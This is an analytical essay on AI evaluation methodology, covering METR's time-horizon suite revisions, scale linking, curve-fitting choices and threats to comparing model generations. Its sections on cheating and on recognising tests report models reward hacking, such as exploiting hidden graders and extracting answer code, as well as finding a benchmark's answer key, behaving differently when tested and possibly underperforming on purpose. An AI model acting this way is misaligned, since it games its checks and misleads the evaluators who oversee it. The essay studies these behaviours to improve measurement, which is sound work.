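METR's suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, as METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. It also updated 53 tasks, rewriting the definitions of 27, revising the human completion times of 13, and doing both for the other 13. The tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or weaknesses that made reward hacking easy. The 102 tasks that stayed the same make up less than half of the new suite.

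This was still a mild replacement, because all the new tasks came from HCAST, which METR had already used for the original suite, and had since passed quality checks. METR mainly wanted to measure strong models better, so it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 went from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

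METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had one. It published old and new values side by side for these seven:

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
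| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Both suites rank the models in the same order, as they should if they measure one ability. This is fairly weak evidence, because the models range from early 2023 to late 2025 and 155 of the 228 tasks were carried over in some form. The gaps between models changed a lot. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 GPT-4 on the old suite and 59 times as long on the new one. Under a policy with a three-hour threshold, GPT-5 would have been below the threshold on the old suite and above it on the new one.

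Growth therefore looks faster on the new suite. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when measured since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 when measured since 2024. Measured since 2019, it stayed at 196 days, partly because both trends use the same values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR didn't rerun those models, which would have required major changes to the scaffold.

METR points out that the new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old confidence interval, but explains that this is less reassuring than it sounds because the two task suites overlap heavily. The interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, so results from overlapping suites should have been closer together than the interval allows.

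### Whether the tasks or the software caused the shift

A change of infrastructure can alter scores by itself, because it changes the scaffold. METR checked for this by running three models on both suites with both pieces of software, which gives four horizons for each model (in minutes):

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
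| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the new tasks, the choice between Vivaria and Inspect made almost no difference. On the old ones, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. Switching to the new tasks raised o3's time horizon by 23% with Vivaria and by 53% with Inspect, but barely changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon with either program. METR concludes that most of the change came from the tasks and from random variation between runs.

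METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It calls this a natural consequence of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria, and it thinks the better suite justifies a slight change in what is being estimated. This is an important concession to the view that scores describe a set of tasks. The order of the models stayed the same after the revision, but the growth rate depended partly on which tasks METR had included.

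### Linking the old scale to the new one

Testers can try to convert between versions by linking them, which means putting both sets of scores on one scale by means of shared models or shared tasks. The simplest link for time horizons is a straight line between their logarithms:

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

Logarithms to base 2 count doublings. The constant a shifts every model by the same amount on this scale. If b is 1, every horizon is multiplied by the same factor and the doubling time doesn't change. If b is more than 1, one doubling on the old suite corresponds to b doublings on the new one, so a doubling time of D days becomes D/b days.

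In the preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, which has evidence up to August, Costa (2026) fitted this line to seven models that METR had measured on both suites. He estimated b at 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). One doubling on the old scale would then be an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one (2^1.206 ≈ 2.3). Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, so the stretch is large enough to account for most of the drop to 131 days.

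A line fitted to the seven pairs in METR's table has a slope of about 1.26, well inside Costa's interval. On this line, the two suites give the same horizon at about one hour. A ten-minute horizon on the old suite becomes about six minutes on the new one, and a four-hour horizon becomes almost six hours. But the line predicts individual models poorly. It puts Claude Opus 4.5 at more than seven hours, while METR measured five hours and 20 minutes.

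The stretch also comes almost entirely from the two versions of GPT-4. A line through the other five models has a slope of about 1.03. Their horizons were about 23% longer on the new suite, with little sign of a stretch. But because these five models are so close together, the 95% interval for the slope runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.5, so there could still be a stretch like the one Costa found. Costa tried leaving out one model at a time and got slopes between 1.126 and 1.275. This check can't show how much the result depends on GPT-4, because at least one version always remains to influence the slope.

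A constant adjustment might therefore be enough for a forecaster who compares only recent models, but not for one who measures growth from 2023. The new suite scores the November 2023 GPT-4 at 3.6 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, which gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. If the forecaster starts from the old suite's 8.5 minutes for GPT-4 instead, the doubling time is 4.2 months, so mixing the two scales makes growth look slower.

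Seven models are also too few for a precise link. Costa estimates that his study had a 63% chance of detecting a stretch as large as the one he observed. The usual target for this chance, called statistical power, is 80%, which his data would reach only for slopes about 25% away from 1. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 shared models, nearly all of the 33 that METR had ever measured on the old suite, though fewer might be enough if testers chose them to cover the whole range of scores.

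A 10% stretch would be worth detecting, because it would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 150. Costa's interval also probably leaves out some uncertainty, because his ordinary regression treats the old horizons as exact. Random error in those horizons would tend to make the estimated slope too low. The overlap in tasks would tend to move it towards 1, because a lucky result on a shared task raises a model's horizon on both suites.

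### Links between percentage scores

When tests report percentages, whether the gaps between models' scores stretch from one test to another can depend on the scale the analyst uses. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. The slope was 1.312 with plain percentages, but 0.976, or almost no stretch, with logits (the logarithms of the odds of success).

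The same proportional increase in a model's odds of success adds fewer percentage points when its score is near 100% than when it is near 50%. A model that goes from 80% to 90% has raised its odds from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1, a factor of 2.25. On a harder test where it started at 50%, the same factor would take it to 69%, a gain of 19 points instead of 10.

Logits are a natural choice for scores that can't go above 100%, and the test-taking formula behind both METR's and Epoch AI's scales uses them. But Costa warns that this doesn't make them the only correct choice, and that a slope near 1 doesn't show that the two exams measure the same thing. MMLU-Pro has different questions, more demanding reasoning and a different set of answer options. His comparison also had only a 6% chance of detecting a true difference of the size he observed, and he estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take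 about 23 models with scores on both exams.

Repairing a test can also widen the gap between strong and weak models. Suppose that 10 tasks in a suite of 100 have faulty scoring that rejects every correct answer. A model that can solve every task scores 90%, and a model that can solve half of the faulty tasks and half of the rest scores 45%. Fixing the scoring raises the strong model by 10 points and the weak one by five. Such repairs could have helped recent models more than older ones in METR's revision, but they can't explain why GPT-4's horizon fell.

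Other groups besides METR have had to revise their tests. Costa's timeline of benchmark versions includes corrections, signs of leaked test material, cases of reward hacking and outright replacements across METR's suite, ARC-AGI, SWE-bench, MMLU and other tests. METR supplied 52 of the 71 measurements in his record, or 73%. The record covers only a selection of measurements, but it shows how few long-running series analysts could use to check METR's. If a second group had tested the same models over the same years, analysts could see whether a jump in January 2026 appeared only in METR's data.

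### Whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps

METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, so each doubling of that time adds the same difficulty anywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested a version of this assumption on the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Fithian let the data determine the relationship by fitting a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces.

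The curve was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes. Within that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for models. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than the original method did.

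This may be why GPT-4's horizon moved so far in January. Both values for the November 2023 version, 8.5 and 3.6 minutes, lie in the flat range. If tasks of four and eight minutes are about equally hard, a small change in the success rate can move the curve's 50% crossing by several minutes. The 57% drop might then reflect a very small change in GPT-4's measured performance on the suite.

The flat range also affects how to interpret the trend. If the horizon doubled at a constant rate throughout, the difficulty of the tasks models could handle would have risen faster after they passed 30 minutes than before, and the doubling time alone would not show this acceleration. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots of human time against difficulty alongside the horizons, especially when testers add longer tasks, because nobody knows in advance whether the line stays straight for those tasks.

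### How far the horizon depends on the analysis

METR can also get different horizons from the same tasks and the same runs. In March 2026, after finding the mistake in its curve-fitting, METR checked how much its other choices affected the horizons. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which was close to the limit of what the task suite could measure and so had few failures on long tasks from which to estimate its curve.

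The mistake was a penalty on steep curves, a form of regularisation that grew with the square of the slope, β. It made every fitted curve a little too shallow. This tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, so it exaggerated growth across generations.

A made-up example shows why a shallow curve helps a strong model. Suppose a model succeeds on 75% of four-hour tasks, and the suite has few tasks much longer than that. Using METR's formula, a curve that passes through this point crosses 50% at:

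h = 4 hours × 3^(1/β)

The horizon is 10 hours with β = 1.2 and 25 hours with β = 0.6. The two curves give the same success rate for four-hour tasks and differ only where there is little data.

Results on very easy tasks can determine which of these curves fits best. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the steeper curve predicts a failure rate of about one in 2,700 on one-minute tasks, and the shallower one predicts about one in 53. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks. A few such failures would be extremely unlikely under the steep curve, so the software fits a shallow one, which lengthens the estimated horizon.

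Better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. A tester who added or repaired some very short tasks could therefore change the strongest model's horizon without learning anything new about how it handles long tasks.

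METR tried about a dozen other ways to fit the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave shorter 50% horizons than the standard method, by up to 35%. The version that gave every model the same slope best predicted results on held-back families of tasks. It would also make horizons easier to compare, because one model could no longer overtake another just by having a shallower curve.

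The choice of tasks mattered more. About 15% of the suite is public, and METR recalculated the horizons without those tasks in case models had seen them in training. Most of the 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of this difference came from RE-Bench, whose five research-engineering tasks are all public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine because Opus 4.6 does well on optimisation problems generally. Even so, a handful of the suite's 228 tasks accounted for most of a difference of nearly five hours.

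The human times are also uncertain. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. When estimates are noisy, the largest are more likely to be too high than too low. The longest tasks therefore probably take less time than their labels indicate, and the best models' time horizons are probably overestimated.

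To estimate the size of this error, METR added more noise to the times and used the resulting change in horizons to extrapolate back to a case with no noise. It estimated that the best models' horizons would fall by about 30%, but anything from zero to 60% was plausible. A simpler check, which treated every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The published interval for Opus 4.6 was wider still, from five hours to 66, and its upper limit was more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The estimate of 12 hours was double that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real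 or a statistical artefact. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying that the measurement was extremely noisy.

### An independent check on the doubling time

METR has long argued in its defence that the trend is much more reliable than the individual values. On 29 November 2026, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler tested part of that claim in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The analysis treated the time humans need for each task as uncertain, allowing for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks whose lengths METR had estimated because no one had completed them.

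The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and including the uncertainty in human times widened their intervals by 14%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. This isn't evidence that METR made such an error.

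This check supports METR's defence well, though the author discloses that AI wrote practically all the code. But it changed the human completion times and kept the same tasks. When METR changed the tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell by 21%. So the growth rate seems to depend more on which tasks are in the suite than on how accurately METR has timed them.

ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger engineers, a bias that can't be detected in the public data. The recorded times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy ones. Correcting them would lengthen the upper part of the scale, and growth would be faster than measured. Witkin suspected the opposite error, that the recorded times for long tasks are too long because specialists would be much quicker. ErnestScribbler has asked METR to release information about who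 attempted which tasks, which would help settle this.

### The second-generation suite

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded task suite in Time Horizon 1.1 as nearly saturated and called for longer tasks. METR published results from its next set of tests on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The paper uses both time horizons and MCI, a measure with its own modelling method.

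METR's update adds more open-ended tasks, and tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that require judgement than on coding.

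The longer tasks extend the scale, and the open-ended ones change what it covers. Extending the scale depends on how well METR can estimate the length of tasks that few people will ever be paid to finish. If researchers' guesses are still often wrong by a factor of two or three, a horizon of several days will be at least as uncertain as the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6. An error that grows toward the top of the scale would also distort the growth rate, because it would affect the newest models most.

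The second change could shift horizons even if METR knew every task's length exactly. A model might succeed on 80% of ten-hour tasks that a computer can grade and on 20% of ten-hour tasks that need judgement. If judgement tasks make up a tenth of the suite, the model's overall success rate at that length is 74%, so its horizon is longer than ten hours. If they make up half, the same model's success rate is 50% and its horizon is exactly ten hours. Testers can avoid this by calculating a separate result for each kind of task, which would also show whether progress on one carries over to the other.

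Trends from old and new task suites are easy to confuse. Newsroom America reports that the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the plot METR first published in March 2025 showed a doubling about every seven months. Four months is close to the rate since 2023 on Time Horizon 1.1, which covers different tasks and a shorter period. Someone who took four months as the original rate could see a similar rate in new data and conclude that progress had never sped up.

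### What a sound replacement needs

A new suite should keep some of the old tasks unchanged, across the full range of difficulty, so that testers can score each model on those tasks alone. This is already possible for the January revision, because METR left 102 tasks untouched and has published data for both versions. If growth since 2023 on those tasks was close to the old rate, the added and altered tasks would explain most of the change in rate. If it was close to the new rate, the cause would have to be something else, such as different runs or a different selection of models. Shared tasks become less trustworthy with age, since later models are more likely to have been trained on them.

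Testers also need to rerun old models, not only those near the frontier. The GPT-4 results revealed the stretch in METR's scale, which would probably not have shown up in a link based on the five newer models. But old models can become unavailable to testers. METR managed to run o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks, with the old infrastructure, before OpenAI withdrew them. Developers could help by keeping retired models available to testers, even if customers can no longer use them.

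The timing of the reruns also matters. Once a suite is saturated, only models of middling ability get informative scores on both that suite and its harder successor, and few such models may remain. Testers do better to build the next suite while the current one still separates the leading models.

The hardest requirement is to state which population of tasks the suite represents. METR says the January revision made clear how important this is. A useful statement would be more specific than "software and research" and would give the share of tasks in each field, at each length, with human timings, and with open-ended goals. Testers could then replace a task with another of the same kind, and any change in the mix would be a visible decision. A confidence interval would then describe the uncertainty from sampling tasks from a known population.

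Costa would add each run's test version, prompts, scaffold, computing budget, grading method and date to the record. With that information, a developer whose policy sets a threshold on the old suite could test the models nearest the threshold on both versions and restate it in the new suite's units before the next model arrives.

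## Whether newer models are taking the same test as older ones

Even if a developer never changes a task suite, models from different years may be hard to compare. A newer model may pass in ways the testers never intended, recognise that it is being tested, have practised on similar tasks, or need more computing power to show what it can do. Each of these can break measurement invariance, but they don't all change scores in the same direction, so testers can't fix the problem by subtracting a fixed amount from every new model's score.

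### Cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard type of scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

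The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on what one does with these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR usually counts runs in which the model cheated as failures. This treats the test as a measure of whether the model can do a task in the intended way, and assumes that it couldn't have done so in those runs. A model that could have solved the task but found a shortcut first gets no credit for its ability.

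Leaving the runs out means assuming that the model would have solved those tasks honestly about as often as others of the same length. In Sol's case, doing so also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

Counting the runs as successes treats exploiting the test as part of the ability, which might suit some tests of hacking. But METR's scale is based on how long people took to do the tasks properly, so a model that finds the answer to a 20-hour task in a badly protected file hasn't done the equivalent of 20 hours of human work.

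Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves 30 and fails 30 without cheating, and it cheats on the other 40. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With METR's formula and a slope of 0.6, the corresponding time horizons are about 4, 16 and 66 hours.

The right figure depends on which tasks the model cheats on. If it cheats only on tasks it couldn't otherwise solve, its horizon is 4 hours. If it cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve, its horizon is 16 hours. If it cheats only on tasks it could have solved anyway, its horizon is 66 hours. Testers could find out by closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again.

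METR didn't consider any of Sol's three values a robust measurement. The lowest, 11.3 hours, depends on how much of the cheating METR caught. The other two are far above 16 hours, and METR doesn't trust its suite beyond that length. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest value would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is more than 20 times as long. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and judged that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models. This is a sensible way to make a decision about one model, but if testers use the trend to decide which result to believe, that result can't also serve as new evidence for the trend.

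METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) had reported the problem a year earlier. An early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks. On RE-Bench it cheated in roughly 30% of runs, more than 43 times the HCAST rate, and on one task it eventually cheated in every run. METR suspected that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because the model could see the whole scoring function. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. METR knew of only one person it had hired who had cheated in a comparable way, even though it paid people more for better results.

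METR may also have missed many cases of cheating. When it compared its two detection methods on runs by an older Claude model, each found cases that the other missed.

Cheating can therefore bias comparisons in either direction. If newer models cheat more, undetected cheating makes progress look too fast, while cheating that testers catch and mark as failure can make it look too slow. Better detection could make a new model appear weaker than its predecessor. The rule for scoring cheating may also matter more than it used to. Smith's AI-generated news item, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours with cheating allowed. If those figures are right, the rule changed the result by a factor of 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and by about 24 or more for Sol.

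### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 showed this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. The model noticed that the questions were oddly specific, guessed that they came from BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, point out that the model got around the benchmark with the same skill the benchmark was meant to measure.

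A model that recognizes it is being tested may or may not say so in its answer or written reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports voiced recognition in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. They also cite work in which Anthropic looked for signs of recognition in a model's internal representations. Anthropic found them on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

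Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that models recognise tests far more often than they say so. This is plausible, but the 9% comes from a different evaluation, so these figures can't show how much more often. They also don't show a trend across generations, which researchers could measure only by applying one method to successive models on the same test.

Recognition matters for measurement only if it changes what the model does. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential (ED) as a model's score in test-like conditions minus its score on the same task in conditions like ordinary use. It follows from this definition that, between an old model and a new one:

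change in test score = change in ordinary-use score + change in ED

If the gap between a model's success rates in tests and in ordinary use is the same for an old model and a new one, it doesn't affect the difference between their test scores. But suppose the old model succeeds 40% of the time in tests and 38% in ordinary use, and the new one 60% and 45%. Test scores have risen by 20 points, but 13 of those points come from the gap growing from 2 points to 15. Averaging more test runs wouldn't reveal this, because every run takes place under test conditions.

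Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that testers restrict their claims according to what is known about the differential, the difference between a model's behaviour when it is being tested and when it isn't. A claim that a model can do something under the test's conditions still holds, because the model did it. A claim about how often it does so in use becomes weaker. A claim that some behaviour stays below a limit may turn out to be false. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, under a limit of 10%, but if it schemes 20 percentage points more often when it isn't being tested, the real rate is 25%. They would treat a claim as weakened until someone can estimate the differential.

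When a model may suspect it is being tested, a pass on a dangerous-capability test is more trustworthy than a fail. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the setting. A fail is good evidence that a model lacks the capability only if the model would do no better when it didn't suspect a test. Models might underperform on purpose when they suspect one, which would make a generation that recognizes tests more often look less capable than it is. A pass needs checking too, because a model can pass a web-research test by finding the answer key instead of doing the research.

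The proposal is least useful for tasks that exist only as tests, which are the ones where testers need it most. Estimating the differential requires a version of the task that looks like ordinary use, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that some tasks have no such version. A simulated attack on a power grid may well be one of them. The researchers worked from published reports and didn't measure a differential themselves.

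The clearest causal evidence cited is about a model's conduct, not its ability. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, found that a model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about whether it was being tested. An incident on BrowseComp shows that recognizing a test can also raise a capability score, but one incident isn't enough to estimate the effect on scores in general.

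### Practice on similar tasks

Developers now train models heavily with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task, a computer grades the attempt, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good grade. An automatically graded test provides both the tasks and the grading this method needs. In his January note for METR, Kwa concludes that to write gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance at all, METR would essentially have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do. He considers this hard.

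Training can help a model by giving it the answers to particular tasks, or by giving it practice on the format: a self-contained problem, a command line and a hidden grader. Held-out tasks, which testers keep out of training data, can help to distinguish the two. Take two invented models:

| Tasks | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tasks | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| New private tasks of the same kind | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
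| New private tasks in an unfamiliar format | 30% | 45% | 15 points |

The old model does equally well on the public and private tasks of the same kind, so they are probably about equally hard. The new model's extra 10 points on the public tasks therefore probably come from having seen them. A further 15 points of its gain disappear when the format changes. Some of those points may come from practice with the old format, although the unfamiliar tasks might also need an ability that has improved more slowly.

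Private tasks in the usual format can therefore show whether a model has memorised answers, but not whether it has practised the format. When METR removed the public tasks from its suite, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, but the remaining tasks had the same format, so practice could still have raised the lower figure. Private tasks also have to stay private, so when METR tests open models, it looks for a hosting company that retains no data.

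Whether practice with a test's format makes a score misleading depends on what the test is meant to measure. Someone who breaks into a server usually finds out at once whether an exploit worked, much as a model does in a graded hacking task, so practice on such tasks may produce real hacking ability. That practice is less likely to help with a project in which nobody knows for months whether a decision was right.

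Both kinds of training usually make newer models look better than they are, but habits from training can also hurt their performance. On a programming task in RE-Bench, o3 often wrote code to read the answers as if they were available, when there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because the model seemed to have picked up the habit in training.

Testers can also use tasks that nobody has an answer to yet. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR had six models try to beat the record from March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%.

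So newer models did better even where memorised answers were unlikely to help. They may still have been trained on the contest's code, which is public, and the result comes from only one task.

### Scaffolds and computing budgets

A model can fail a task because it uses up its compute budget before finishing. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues studied this at the UK's AI Security Institute. In their main experiment, they ran three generations of models from each of two developers (Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 to GPT-5.4) on five benchmarks, using the same scaffold, prompts and budgets for every model.

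McFadyen and colleagues measured budgets in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Their limits were 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones for these benchmarks. They allowed five million tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where published evaluations typically allow about 64,000. When a model's working text grew too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers. Only half of the runs gave them feedback on whether each answer was correct.

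Scores kept rising well past the usual budget on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and on two sets of hacking tasks for which the institute had already collected data with other models. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A small fixed budget can therefore make progress look slower than it is, whereas training on similar tasks usually makes it look faster.

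Suppose an old model scores 30% with a budget of one million tokens and 35% with ten million, while a new model scores 35% and 60%. The gap is five points at the small budget and 25 at the large one. Both gaps are correct, but a tester who used only the small budget would miss most of the difference between the models.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems and one of the hacking tests was a single simulated network. Telling a model right away whether its answer is correct is realistic for many hacking tasks, but less so for laboratory work, where a person following a protocol doesn't find out until much later.

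The scaffold can matter just as much. Suppose a new model scores 60% with a standard scaffold and 95% with one its developer designed for it. Someone who compared the 95% with an old model's score on the standard scaffold would credit the new model with 35 points that came from the scaffold.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range and publishing the whole curve. Equal conditions are not necessarily fair, because a scaffold that is neutral between companies may still suit one model better than another, and a million tokens can cost very different amounts with different models. METR's speedrun experiment instead capped spending at $10,000 per run for every model.

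When METR estimates time horizons, it measures something closer to each model's best performance. It tests a new model on a small set of tasks, picks a suitable scaffold, fixes spurious failures and then runs the main suite. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens. This approach is better for ruling out a dangerous capability, because an attacker would use whatever scaffold worked best.

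Testing each model with the testers' best effort is less suitable for measuring growth, because that effort changes too. Testers may have tried an old model with the tools available at the time and never retested it with newer ones. A later scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the hacking benchmark from 5% to 71%. The newest models can also be at a disadvantage, because testers may have little time with them before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

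Matched conditions over a wide range of budgets are better for comparing model generations, provided that testers run both the old and new models with each generation's scaffold (the software around the model). This shows how much of the growth comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. A decision about releasing the new model should still depend on its best result.

### What a direct test of invariance would require

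To check for invariance directly, testers could add one term to the usual test-taking formula:

log-odds of success on task *i* = a_i(θ − b_i) + d_i × G

As before, θ is the model's ability, b_i is the task's difficulty and a_i is the slope. G is 0 for an older generation and 1 for a newer one, so d_i is the advantage newer models have on task *i* beyond what their ability explains. Invariance holds if d_i is zero for every task.

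To estimate d_i, testers need models from different generations with similar ability, such as a large model from 2024 and a small one from 2026. If every new model is far stronger than every old one, testers can't separate the effect of generation from the effect of ability. They also need to give all the models the same scaffolds and budgets, close known loopholes, and include private tasks.

Testers would also need many more runs. If a model's true success rate is 50%, the standard error from METR's usual six runs per task is about 20 percentage points, so only an enormous advantage on a single task would be detectable. A hundred runs would reduce the standard error to five points. Testers could get by with fewer runs per task by pooling similar tasks, for example to see whether newer models have an extra advantage across all tasks with a visible scoring function.

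McFadyen and colleagues tested successive generations of models under identical conditions, which is much of the necessary design. But they set out to measure how scores change with budget, not whether equally able models have equal chances on each task. METR has relied on judgement in at least one decision. It called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, partly because it believed that nothing critical to risk had changed in the model's architecture or training incentives. That belief is a reason to expect the two models to behave alike in a test, but it doesn't confirm that they do.

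As a first attempt, an analyst could take the results Fithian analysed, from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, estimate each system's ability and each task's difficulty, and look for kinds of task on which newer systems do better than their ability predicts. This would reveal only advantages that differ between kinds of task. If newer models had the same unearned advantage on every task, the results would look the same as if they were more able.

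## Whether autonomy scores predict work outside the test

A task suite could measure the same thing in every generation of models and still predict real work poorly. Nobody can check this safely for most dangerous capabilities. Autonomy is an exception because programmers and AI researchers give the same models real work every day, and evaluators can compare the results with the test scores.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

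In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, a research update from August 2025, METR compared automatic scoring with human review of the same work. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers 38% of the time. But METR's reviewers read the code and found that none of it could be added to the projects without changes. It often lacked tests or documentation, or was untidy.

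The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed, on tasks that took people about 1.3 hours. So the human verdict also depends on what reviewers are asked to judge. An agent that leaves 26 minutes of work on such a task may well have saved someone time, though a strict reviewer would give it zero.

METR published a larger check in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code). Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI agents built on models from mid-2024 to late 2025. They also reviewed human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the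 benchmark's tests.

The agents had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. METR therefore didn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what the models could do.

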